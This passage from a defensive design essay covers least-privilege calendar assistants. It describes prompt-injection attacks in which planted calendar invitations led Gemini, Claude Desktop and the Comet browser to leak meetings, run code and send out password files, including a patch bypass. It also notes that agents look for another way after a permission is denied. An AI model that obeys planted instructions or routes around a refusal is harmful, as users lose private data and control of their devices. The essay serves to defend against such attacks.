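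The estimate is fragile because the "unlikely" band ends at 1.2, and one more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33. All six risks that fell to medium would then be high. The score would rise by that point if an attacker needed weeks instead of months. The team did not test the defences, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues suggest that motivated attackers may find the work easier than the estimate assumes.

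Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Before publication, Google added more user confirmations, stricter handling of suspicious links and a classifier that looks for planted instructions. It then reran the original prompts with many variations. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had sent the company videos of them working on their own accounts.

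None of these changes took a tool away from Gemini. Nassi and colleagues favour this approach. They argue that good security should make a feature safe instead of disabling it, and that most users can't judge which permissions to refuse. They still advise users to switch off every helper they don't need. They are right about users, but that is also a reason for the developer to choose a small set of tools for them.

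### Reading and creating: the January 2026 attack

The security company Miggo found another way to attack Gemini after Google had made these changes, and this one needed nothing except the calendar. As The Hacker News describes it, the attacker sent an invitation with instructions in its description. When the user later asked an ordinary question, such as whether there were any meetings on Tuesday, Gemini did three things:

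1. It summarised all the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones.
2. It created a new event and wrote the summary into the event's description.
3. It gave the user a harmless answer.

The attack depended on who could see the user's new events. According to Miggo, many companies' calendar settings let the attacker see the new event and read the summary. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) reports that the harmless answer was that the time slot was free, so the user had no reason to look for a new entry.

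Permission to read calendar events and permission to create them are each fairly harmless alone, but together they let an attacker exfiltrate data. Gemini needed read access to summarise the meetings and create access to put the summary in an event.

The attack also shows the limits of looking for suspicious text. A user might well ask an assistant to summarise a day's meetings and save the result in an event. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* quotes Miggo's explanation that the instructions were innocuously worded and became harmful only when Gemini carried them out with the user's permissions. Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, said the method worked despite the changes Google had made after the 2025 attacks. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

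### From a calendar event to the user's computer

Two later reports from 2026 describe calendar events that led an assistant out of the calendar and into the user's own machine.

The first attack is on Claude Desktop, whose extensions are small programs that give Claude additional tools. They run with the user's full rights on the computer, without a sandbox. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test in which Claude had access to Google Calendar and to an extension that runs commands. An event with an ordinary title contained plain instructions to download some code and run it. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", and Claude followed the instructions.

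LayerX, a browser security company, gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and counted 50 affected extensions. Anthropic declined to fix it. The company told Infosecurity Magazine (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*) that the user must have installed the tools deliberately and allowed them to run without prompts. It recommended the same caution as with any third-party software.

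Anthropic is right that the user's choices exposed the computer, and the request was vague enough to cover almost anything in the events. But a person who installs a calendar connector one month and a command runner another probably does not think of them as a single system. LayerX objects that no code stopped text from the calendar reaching the tool that runs commands. The attack shows, on a real product, the danger of adding `run_command` to a calendar assistant.

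In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the attack on the Comet browser began when the user asked its agent to accept a meeting. The invitation opened with believable details of a job interview, followed by a long stretch of blank lines. Instructions below them, where few people would scroll, sent the agent to a website that the researchers ran. The site led the agent to the files on the user's computer, where it found and read a file of dummy passwords. It then sent the passwords to the researchers by opening a web address that contained them. In one version, Comet displayed a warning, but only after it had sent the data.

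Zenity used two of its own accounts to refine the text until it worked reliably with many different requests. A real attacker could do the same in private and then need only one attempt against the target.

In January 2026, Perplexity responded with a restriction in ordinary code to stop the agent from opening addresses of local files, whatever the model decides. Within days Zenity bypassed it by putting a different prefix in front of the same kind of address, and a second patch in February closed that gap. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults predicts this sort of mistake. A rule that allowed only ordinary web addresses would have blocked both versions.

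Zenity (2026) published the findings in March as part of a family of flaws in several agentic browsers. The block protects the user's files, but an agent that can open any web address could in principle still send out other things it reads, including the calendar.

### When private data, untrusted text and a way out meet

In the attacks that stole information, the same agent could access private data, read text written by an outsider, and send information out. Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The private data may be a diary or a password file, and the agent may send it out through a web address or, as in Miggo's case, a field of a calendar event.

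Later that year Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers changes as well as messages.

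This rule doesn't fit calendars neatly because `read_events` supplies both private data and untrusted text. Adding almost any tool that writes, sends or opens something then completes the combination. A free/busy tool supplies much less private data or untrusted text.

Stolen data often leaves through a tool that nobody thinks of as a means of communication. The Hacker News reports a warning from the security company Praetorian that any field, log or file an agent can write to may become a channel for leaking data. A developer applying least privilege should therefore ask who can see the result of each call, including colleagues with access to the calendar.

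Both rules describe data theft better than sabotage. A stranger's instruction and a tool that opens windows were enough for Gemini to open a window, without any of the user's private information. An agent with untrusted input and the power to change things, but no private data, satisfies the Rule of Two and can still do damage. The developer of a calendar assistant should add a separate check on what a stranger could make it change.

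### Permissions that combine across agents

Checking each agent separately can also miss a risky combination, because one agent may write where another reads. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, July 2026) proposes a way to find such combinations before the agents run. The paper is about large companies with many agents, but the idea also applies to a household with two assistants.

Suppose a create-only assistant can add events to the family calendar. A separate home assistant reads that calendar to warm the house before people return, and it can also open the windows. The create-only assistant has no tool for windows, but someone who gets it to add a misleading event may still get them opened, because the home assistant reads the event later. Miller's Bob had authority over a file in the same way, through Alice.

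Parisel says that two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other reads, or if they can send each other messages. Meetings that pass a test of importance become arrows in a graph. An agent's effective autonomy is then everything that it, or any agent it can reach along the arrows, is permitted to do:

$$\mathcal{E}(U) = \bigcup_{V:\ U \rightsquigarrow^{*} V} \mathcal{A}(V)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(V)$ is the set of actions assigned to agent $V$, and $U \rightsquigarrow^{*} V$ means that $V$ is $U$ or can be reached from $U$ by following arrows. If there is an arrow from the create-only assistant to the home assistant, the create-only assistant's effective autonomy includes opening the windows.

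A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy spreads across the organisation beyond a set limit, someone has approved every link in the system, and no two agents combine powers that the policy keeps apart. An agent that can influence whoever approves its requests would violate the third condition.

The test of importance depends on distance. Parisel arranges resources in a tree, like the folders on a computer, and defines the distance between two different resources as

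$$d = F \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

where $D$ is the depth of the smallest branch that contains both, and $F$ is a factor from 1 to 2 for how sensitive they are. If the calendar and the windows share only the root of the tree, $D$ is 0, and with $F$ at 1 the distance is 0.5. A calendar and an inbox within the same account, one level down, are 0.125 apart. Actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

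An arrow connects two agents that share a resource only if the greatest distance between what the first can write and what the second can *read* reaches a threshold. In the household example, if the home assistant reads only the calendar, that distance is zero, so any threshold above zero removes the arrow, even though the home assistant can open windows. The separate limit on spread may still flag the home assistant, because its own actions are 0.5 apart. Setting the threshold to zero restores the arrow and is safer for two assistants that share a calendar.

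Parisel describes the graph as a worst-case screen that does not prove data flows along any path. The paper works through one invented company and includes no experiment, so nobody knows how many false alarms the method would raise in practice.

### What can still go wrong with a create-only assistant

The two-tool assistant reads no invitations, so neither attack on Gemini could reach it, and its model receives no calendar entries that it could leak. The assistant still has some exposure to outsiders.

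The remaining route for an attack is text the user supplies. Hidden instructions in a pasted email could lead the model to create a false entry, such as "Dentist moved to 4 pm" for a 2 pm appointment. The assistant can't change the real entry, so both stay on the calendar, and an attentive user will notice the conflict. A false entry for a new event is harder to spot because nothing on the calendar contradicts it.

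Planted text could also make the assistant flood the calendar, up to whatever daily quota the harness enforces, and the user would have to delete the entries by hand. An attacker who wants only to clutter someone's calendar can send invitations directly, so the assistant adds little to this danger, except that its entries are more credible because they look like the user's own.

That credibility matters more if another assistant reads the calendar later. Suppose the pasted email leads the create-only assistant to add an event whose title is an instruction, and the user later asks Gemini about the week. Gemini, which can do far more than the create-only assistant, would then read the attacker's text. The setting that keeps out invitations from unknown senders would not apply, because the user's own account created the event.

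A narrow title field makes such a note harder to write. The planted titles that Nassi and colleagues printed are all well over the narrow schema's 80-character limit, so it would have rejected all of them. A shorter instruction might still work, and their two-invitation leak shows that an attacker can combine separate entries.

Putting the assistant's entries on a separate calendar would help only if other assistants ignored that calendar, and Gemini has been able to read secondary calendars since January 2026. For more reliable protection, the developers of those other assistants should treat every calendar entry as untrusted, whoever appears to have created it.

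### Which restriction would have blocked which attack

A developer can restrict an assistant at four layers, and the table shows whether a restriction at each layer alone would have stopped each attack. These verdicts are inferences from how each attack worked, because nobody has rerun the attacks with the restrictions in place.

| Attack | Tool catalogue | Arguments | Permissions | Selection for each task |
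|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive or spam reply (Gemini, 2025) | Only by removing the tool that reads events | No: reading was what the user asked for | Yes, with free/busy access, because titles never arrive | No: the task needs the reading tool |
| Deleted event (Gemini, 2025) | Yes: no deleting tool | Partly: a rule could allow deletion only of an event the user named | Yes with read-only access; no if Google's permission also covers adding events | Yes: a question about the week needs no deletion |
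| Windows, boiler and lights (Gemini, 2025) | Yes: no home tool | Partly: a rule could allow lights but refuse windows | Yes: no link to the home account | Yes: the question needs no home tool |
| Video stream through Zoom (Gemini, 2025) | Yes: no tool that opens links or apps | Partly: a list of approved sites fails if it includes Zoom | Only if the user denies Zoom the camera | Yes: the question needs no link |
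| Meeting titles sent through the browser (Gemini, 2025) | Yes: no tool that opens links | Yes: open only addresses the user typed | Yes, with free/busy access, because there are no titles to leak | Yes: the question needs no link |
| Summary written into a new event (Gemini, 2026) | Yes: reading or creating, but not both | Largely: a private event with no description field | Yes with read-only access; with free/busy access only times could leak | Yes: the question needs only the reading tool |
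| Code run from an event (Claude Desktop, 2026) | Yes: no tool that runs commands | No: any command is valid text | Partly: a sandbox limits the damage | Probably, but "take care of it" is vague enough to mislead a selector |
| Local files sent out (Comet, 2026) | No: the browser is the tool the product is built on | Yes: a block on local file addresses, which was Perplexity's remedy | Yes: no access to the user's files | No: accepting the meeting needs the browser |
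| False entry or planted note from pasted text (create-only assistant) | No: it needs only the creating tool | Partly: short titles without links | Only if the user must save each draft | No: the user asked for an event |

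## Restoring usefulness without wide access

Users of a create-only assistant will soon ask for things it can't do, such as warning them about a clash, finding a free hour, moving or canceling an event, or inviting someone. Each of these jobs needs much less access than `read_events`, `update_event`, `delete_event` and a guest list would provide together. Adding all four would recreate the combination behind the attacks on Gemini.

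| What the user wants | Narrowest addition | Risk that returns |
|---|---|---|
| A warning about a clash | The harness compares the new event with the user's busy times and warns the user on screen | None through the model, which learns nothing, but the app needs permission to see busy times |
| A free hour | A tool that returns up to three free start times | The model learns when the user is free, and repeated queries reveal patterns |
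| To move or cancel an event | A tool that accepts only entries the assistant created | Planted text could move or cancel those entries |
| To invite someone | A button that opens the event in the calendar app, where the user picks the guests | Guests see a title that the model wrote |
| To add an event from an email or invitation | A second model without tools, which reads the text and returns only a date, a time and a length | An outsider can supply a wrong time |

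### A tool that returns only free times

`find_free_slot` accepts a length, an earliest time and a latest time, and returns up to three start times. The harness reads the calendar and passes only those start times to the model, withholding details such as titles, notes and guest lists. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar limit for a booking assistant.

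Suppose the user asks for an hour on Thursday 10 December, preferably before lunch. Between 09:00 and 17:00, the calendar has a project review from 10:00 to 11:00 and a hospital appointment from 13:30 to 15:00. The harness takes the earliest free hour in each gap and returns 09:00, 11:00 and 15:00. The model suggests 11:00 and calls `create_event` when the user agrees.

Anyone who knows the harness's rule can still tell from the three times that one event ends at 11:00 and another at 15:00. The harness could hide this by choosing at random among the free hours.

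Repeated queries reveal more. Five eight-hour days contain 160 quarter-hours, so a model could map the working week in 160 queries by asking about each one. Better questions could reduce that number to no fewer than 13. Each answer lists up to three of a day's 32 start times, which allows 5,489 possible answers, or about 12.4 bits per query. A limit of five queries a day would spread 13 queries over at least three days. Even without event titles, an hour blocked every Tuesday for months suggests a standing commitment, and one more clue may identify it.

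In a sample dialogue in *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), one agent keeps asking another about someone's free slots. The second agent, a model answering the questions itself, lists the slots and adds that midday is usually for breaks and personal time, and that legal consultations and medical appointments are seldom scheduled then. `find_free_slot` can't add such remarks because it is ordinary code that returns times.

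*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents reveal when they negotiate. Five agents, each with a private calendar of 16 slots, exchange messages to try to arrange five meetings. The leakage score records how far an observer's belief about each slot moves from an even chance of being busy, so proving that one slot is busy adds 0.5. When moving any event carried the same penalty, average scores ranged from 5.3 for Llama 4 Maverick to 19.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Revealing more did not reliably lead to more meetings. Qwen 3.6 Plus arranged 93% of its meetings with a score of 10.5, while DeepSeek arranged 90% with a score nearly twice as high.

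Some models withhold private details without being told to. In an example from *Capable but Careless* (2026), a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send someone named Jane the day's busy times. The calendar included an oncology follow-up, a harassment complaint and an interview with a competitor, and the model sent only the times. But it had read the titles, so an attacker could have planted an instruction to send them. With `find_free_slot`, the user doesn't have to rely on the model's discretion.

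Google's free/busy scope is enough for both the clash warning and the slot finder. On an iPhone, both features need full calendar access, so only the harness keeps event titles from the model.

### Changing only the assistant's own entries

Moving or cancelling an entry is riskier than adding one because it can destroy an appointment the user relies on. Many such requests concern entries the assistant has just made. In the MacStories test, the reviewer wanted to move reminders that Claude had created minutes earlier. A tool that could change only the assistant's own entries would have been enough.

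The harness can enforce that limit by issuing its own identifiers. When `create_event` succeeds, Google returns the new event's ID. The harness stores the ID in a private table next to a short number, and gives the model only the number, as in "entry 12, Tuesday 14:00". The new tool, `change_entry`, accepts an entry number and either a new time or a cancellation. The harness looks up the ID for that number and sends the request to Google. If the number isn't in the table, the model gets an error.

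A number that the model guesses or a planted instruction supplies can match only an entry the assistant created, because the table has no numbers for appointments that the user or other people added. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) handles files in a similar way. A model that has read untrusted text may return only a whole number, which ordinary code converts into a file path.

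In a later conversation, the model no longer has the entry numbers. A tool that listed old entries with their titles would give it text that may have come from a pasted email, so the harness can instead show the list to the user, who taps an entry to supply its number. The user may also have added guests to an entry since the assistant created it, and moving the entry would then send them an email. The harness should therefore check for guests before each change and leave any entry that has them to the user.

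Google's `calendar.app.created` scope lets an assistant create a separate calendar and manage events only there, a limit that Google's server enforces. On an iPhone, an app with write-only access can't find its own events again, so it needs full access to change or delete them.

The user can no longer ask the assistant to move a haircut appointment they typed in themselves. The assistant can instead open the calendar app on that day, and the user can move the appointment with a few taps.

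### One model reads and another acts

Some requests, such as "add Friday's dinner" when the details are in an email, depend on text that a stranger may have written. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

The create-only assistant is close to the simplest of these designs, in which the model turns a request into a predefined call and sees no outside text. A second design is like freezing the choice of tools, except that it fixes the exact list of actions. If the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is one calendar read and one email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in the calendar can change the email's text, but it can't change the recipient or add a step.

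The dual-model design, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, goes further. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, builds on this by having the privileged model write a short program. For the dinner, it might look like this:

```
email = find_email("dinner on Friday")
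start = reader("When does the dinner start?", email, type = datetime)
create_event(title = "Dinner", start = start, length = 120)
```

The privileged model writes all three lines from the user's sentence alone. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs them. The quarantined model, here called `reader`, receives the email and has to return a date and time. The interpreter passes that answer to `create_event` without showing it to the privileged model. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox, the reader may try to follow it, but it has no tools and can return only a date and time.

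CaMeL also tracks where each value came from. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) shows why this matters by describing a flaw that DeepMind found in Willison's design. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. A line planted in the notes can make the model that reads them return the attacker's address, which has the right type and looks like any other. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a policy can require the user's approval unless the recipient is already trusted.

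### What the separation costs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't measure usefulness, but they expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little of it, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote.

Measurements of CaMeL are less encouraging. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five models on a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The average matches the drop that Sharma and colleagues measured on AgentDojo. The loss can be severe with a weak model. In tests reported in *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini stopped every attack but completed only about 30% of ordinary tasks.

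Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, so their figures show only the effect of separating planning from reading. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed on AgentDojo's banking account.

One cause of the loss is that the privileged model has to write code to handle each tool's output before it has seen any. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of every output format to get reasonable results. A program written in advance also can't adapt when the email turns out to propose two dates.

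Jacob and colleagues reduced the loss of usefulness by letting the acting model see the reader's answers, provided each is a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. They tested this on several agents, including one that arranges meetings by email. They simulated 100 pairs of people, each with a week of one-hour slots, and in the attacks the other party asked for the user's calendar with all its descriptions. The undefended agent, which ran on GPT-4o, leaked private details in 63% of the email threads. In the defended version, a reader converted each thread into a list of preset time slots, and only that list reached the model that could see the calendar. Leaks fell to zero, and the agent arranged 91% of meetings correctly, compared with 90% without the defence.

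The method suits calendars because a proposed time, unlike a bug report, fits into a short list. When the same team protected an agent that fixes software bugs, its success rate fell from 68.3% to 45.0%.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that use websites by covering the untrusted parts of a page with labelled placeholders. The agent can ask a quarantined model about a placeholder and gets back a typed value. The user must approve any question that needs a free-text answer. On ten test sites, one of them a calendar, three models completed about as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose checks are always on. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

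Allowing fewer possible answers gives an outsider less influence over the agent. *L3M* (2026) describes a reader that must reply with one of three words, so each call gives the author of the text at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the acting agent, as long as the call's timing and failures carry no information. A reply that picks one slot from a week of hourly slots carries about 6 bits.

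None of these designs checks whether the answer is true. A malicious email can make the reader return 03:00, a valid time, for a dinner at 19:00. The protection also disappears if text from the reader enters another agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first agent put a summary of job applicants into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction hidden in the applicants' data then made the notification agent email the summary to an outsider. Sending the summary through a separate data channel that the notification agent's planning model can't read stopped such attacks, but reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

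### When a confirmation protects the user

Inviting Priya to lunch and inviting an attacker require the same action, so narrowing the tool can't separate them, but the user can tell them apart. In the strongest form of confirmation, the assistant only drafts the event and the user saves it, as with Apple's system editor. The user can also add the guests there, so the model never supplies an address, and the user sees the title before the invitation goes to Priya.

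Even a careful user can miss a problem in a draft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that reviewing an action is much harder through a voice interface than on a desktop, and that an attacker can encode data in characters that don't appear on screen. The harness should therefore reject invisible characters before it shows a draft.

Most confirmations are quicker than reviewing a draft but protect the user less. When Anthropic's Claude first asks to use an iPhone's calendar or reminders, the user can choose "Allow once", "Always allow" or "Don't allow". "Always allow" saves effort, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that it silently widens what the user trusts. A user who chooses it while adding a dentist appointment also approves every later action the permission covers.

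People who are asked to approve every action eventually stop paying attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most of the commands were probably safe.

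According to the website Hyrax, which summarised Anthropic's data, testers who reviewed commands by hand stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A model that screened the same commands stopped 89%. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual review with that model, so it had a reason to present manual review unfavourably, but the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue.

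People without a software background also approve things they never asked for. Yan (2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Some had to approve each action separately, some relied on a model's review, and some set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

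The standing rules protected people least. The share of excessive actions they stopped was 20 percentage points lower than with separate approval, although they cut prompts from 18 to about 11. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under these rules, participants had approved 133 when prompted. Separate approval did better here, but 18 prompts may be too few for fatigue to set in.

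The information in an approval prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect. Anthropic's data, as reported by Hyrax, suggest that people can review carefully when the request is worth reading. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of single prompts.

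*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tied each approval to one exact effect. With simulated approvers, agents completed all 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. That burden is light, though heavier than in MiniScope's simulation, where users confirmed 18% to 60% of their requests. But an attacker who flooded the simulated approver with prompts always got an approval when the number of prompts was unlimited, and got one 45% to 60% of the time when it was limited.

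A confirmation protects the user when it is rare, concerns something that is hard to reverse, and shows the effect in plain words, such as "Send an invitation to priya@example.com for Friday at 13:00". If one appears for every reminder, the user starts approving them out of habit. The phone assistant therefore adds entries without asking and drafts each invitation for the user to confirm.

A confirmation prompt also has to appear in the right place. Google had already added confirmations to Gemini before the January 2026 attack, in which Gemini copied private meetings into a new event. The Hacker News quotes the researchers as saying this happened without any direct user interaction. A prompt that displayed the new event's description would have shown the user the copied meetings.

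*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, notes that agents look for another way after a user denies a request. A calendar assistant that is refused permission to move an entry could cancel it and create a new one at the other time. After a refusal, the harness should therefore block all further changes to that entry until the user sends a new request.

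### Undo and a log

The assistant can add, move and cancel entries without asking first, because the user can reverse all three actions. The harness saves the old version of an entry before each change, then shows a short notice, such as "Moved Dentist from 14:00 to 16:00", with an undo button. It removes cancelled entries from the calendar but keeps a copy for 30 days. This design does not rely on users checking changes in advance, which they do unreliably, according to the approval figures.

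A log helps the user undo changes when they notice a problem later. Each entry should give the time, the tool, the arguments and the request that led to the call, and should mark calls that used pasted text. Claude's iPhone app keeps its tool calls in the conversation history, which helps if the user remembers the right conversation, but a single list of everything the assistant has changed is easier to check. The model should have no tool for reading or editing the log, because planted text in the log could reach the model again, or a misled model could erase the evidence.

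Undo can't reverse effects outside the calendar. Nobody can recall an invitation email, and restoring a cancelled appointment on Friday is no use to someone who missed it on Thursday. Outside effects therefore need confirmation, and changes to entries that start within a day or so need a more prominent notice than other changes. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in prompts whether the user can reverse an action, which would also help people decide which prompts need more attention.

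### A design procedure, applied to the phone assistant

A developer can combine these measures in seven steps.

1. List the jobs that users ask for. For the phone assistant, these are adding appointments and reminders, finding a free hour, noticing clashes, moving or cancelling entries, adding an event from an email, and inviting people.
2. Decide who has to do each job. The harness can detect clashes and the user can pick guests, so neither job needs a tool. The other five do, though adding an appointment from a request and from an email can share `create_event`.
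3. Write the narrowest call for each remaining job, and let the harness supply every argument it can. The model never chooses a calendar, a guest or Google's event ID.
4. Keep outside text away from the acting model. When the user pastes an email, the app stores it and gives the model only a label. A reader without tools turns the text into a start time, a length and one of 16 preset titles.
5. Request the smallest permissions. With a Google account, the `calendar.app.created` and `calendar.freebusy` scopes cover every calendar tool. The harness keeps the token, and reminders stay on the phone under their own permission.
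6. Examine the whole set at once. The model can learn when the user is busy but no titles or notes, and outsiders can influence only the reader's three values. The remaining way out is through colleagues who can see when the assistant's calendar is busy, and they see times only. At worst, a malicious email puts a false entry on the calendar, and the user can remove it with one tap.
7. Give reversible actions an undo button and a line in the log, and reserve confirmation for invitations. Then test the assistant with ordinary requests, planted instructions and calls to tools that don't exist, and repeat steps 3 to 7 whenever the catalogue changes.

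The procedure leads to a catalogue of five tools.

| Tool | What it accepts and returns | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| `create_event` | A short title, start, length and limited recurrence; returns an entry number | It is the assistant's main job, and the harness can warn the user about clashes without telling the model |
| `create_reminder` | A short text and a time; returns an entry number | Some tasks don't occupy time on the calendar |
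| `find_free_slot` | A length and a range of dates; returns up to three start times, five queries a day | It replaces `read_events` for scheduling, without titles or notes |
| `change_entry` | An entry number and a new time or a cancellation | It corrects the assistant's own mistakes and can't touch anyone else's appointments |
| `extract_details` | The label of a pasted text; returns a start, a length and a preset title | It lets the user add an event from an email without exposing the acting model to the text |
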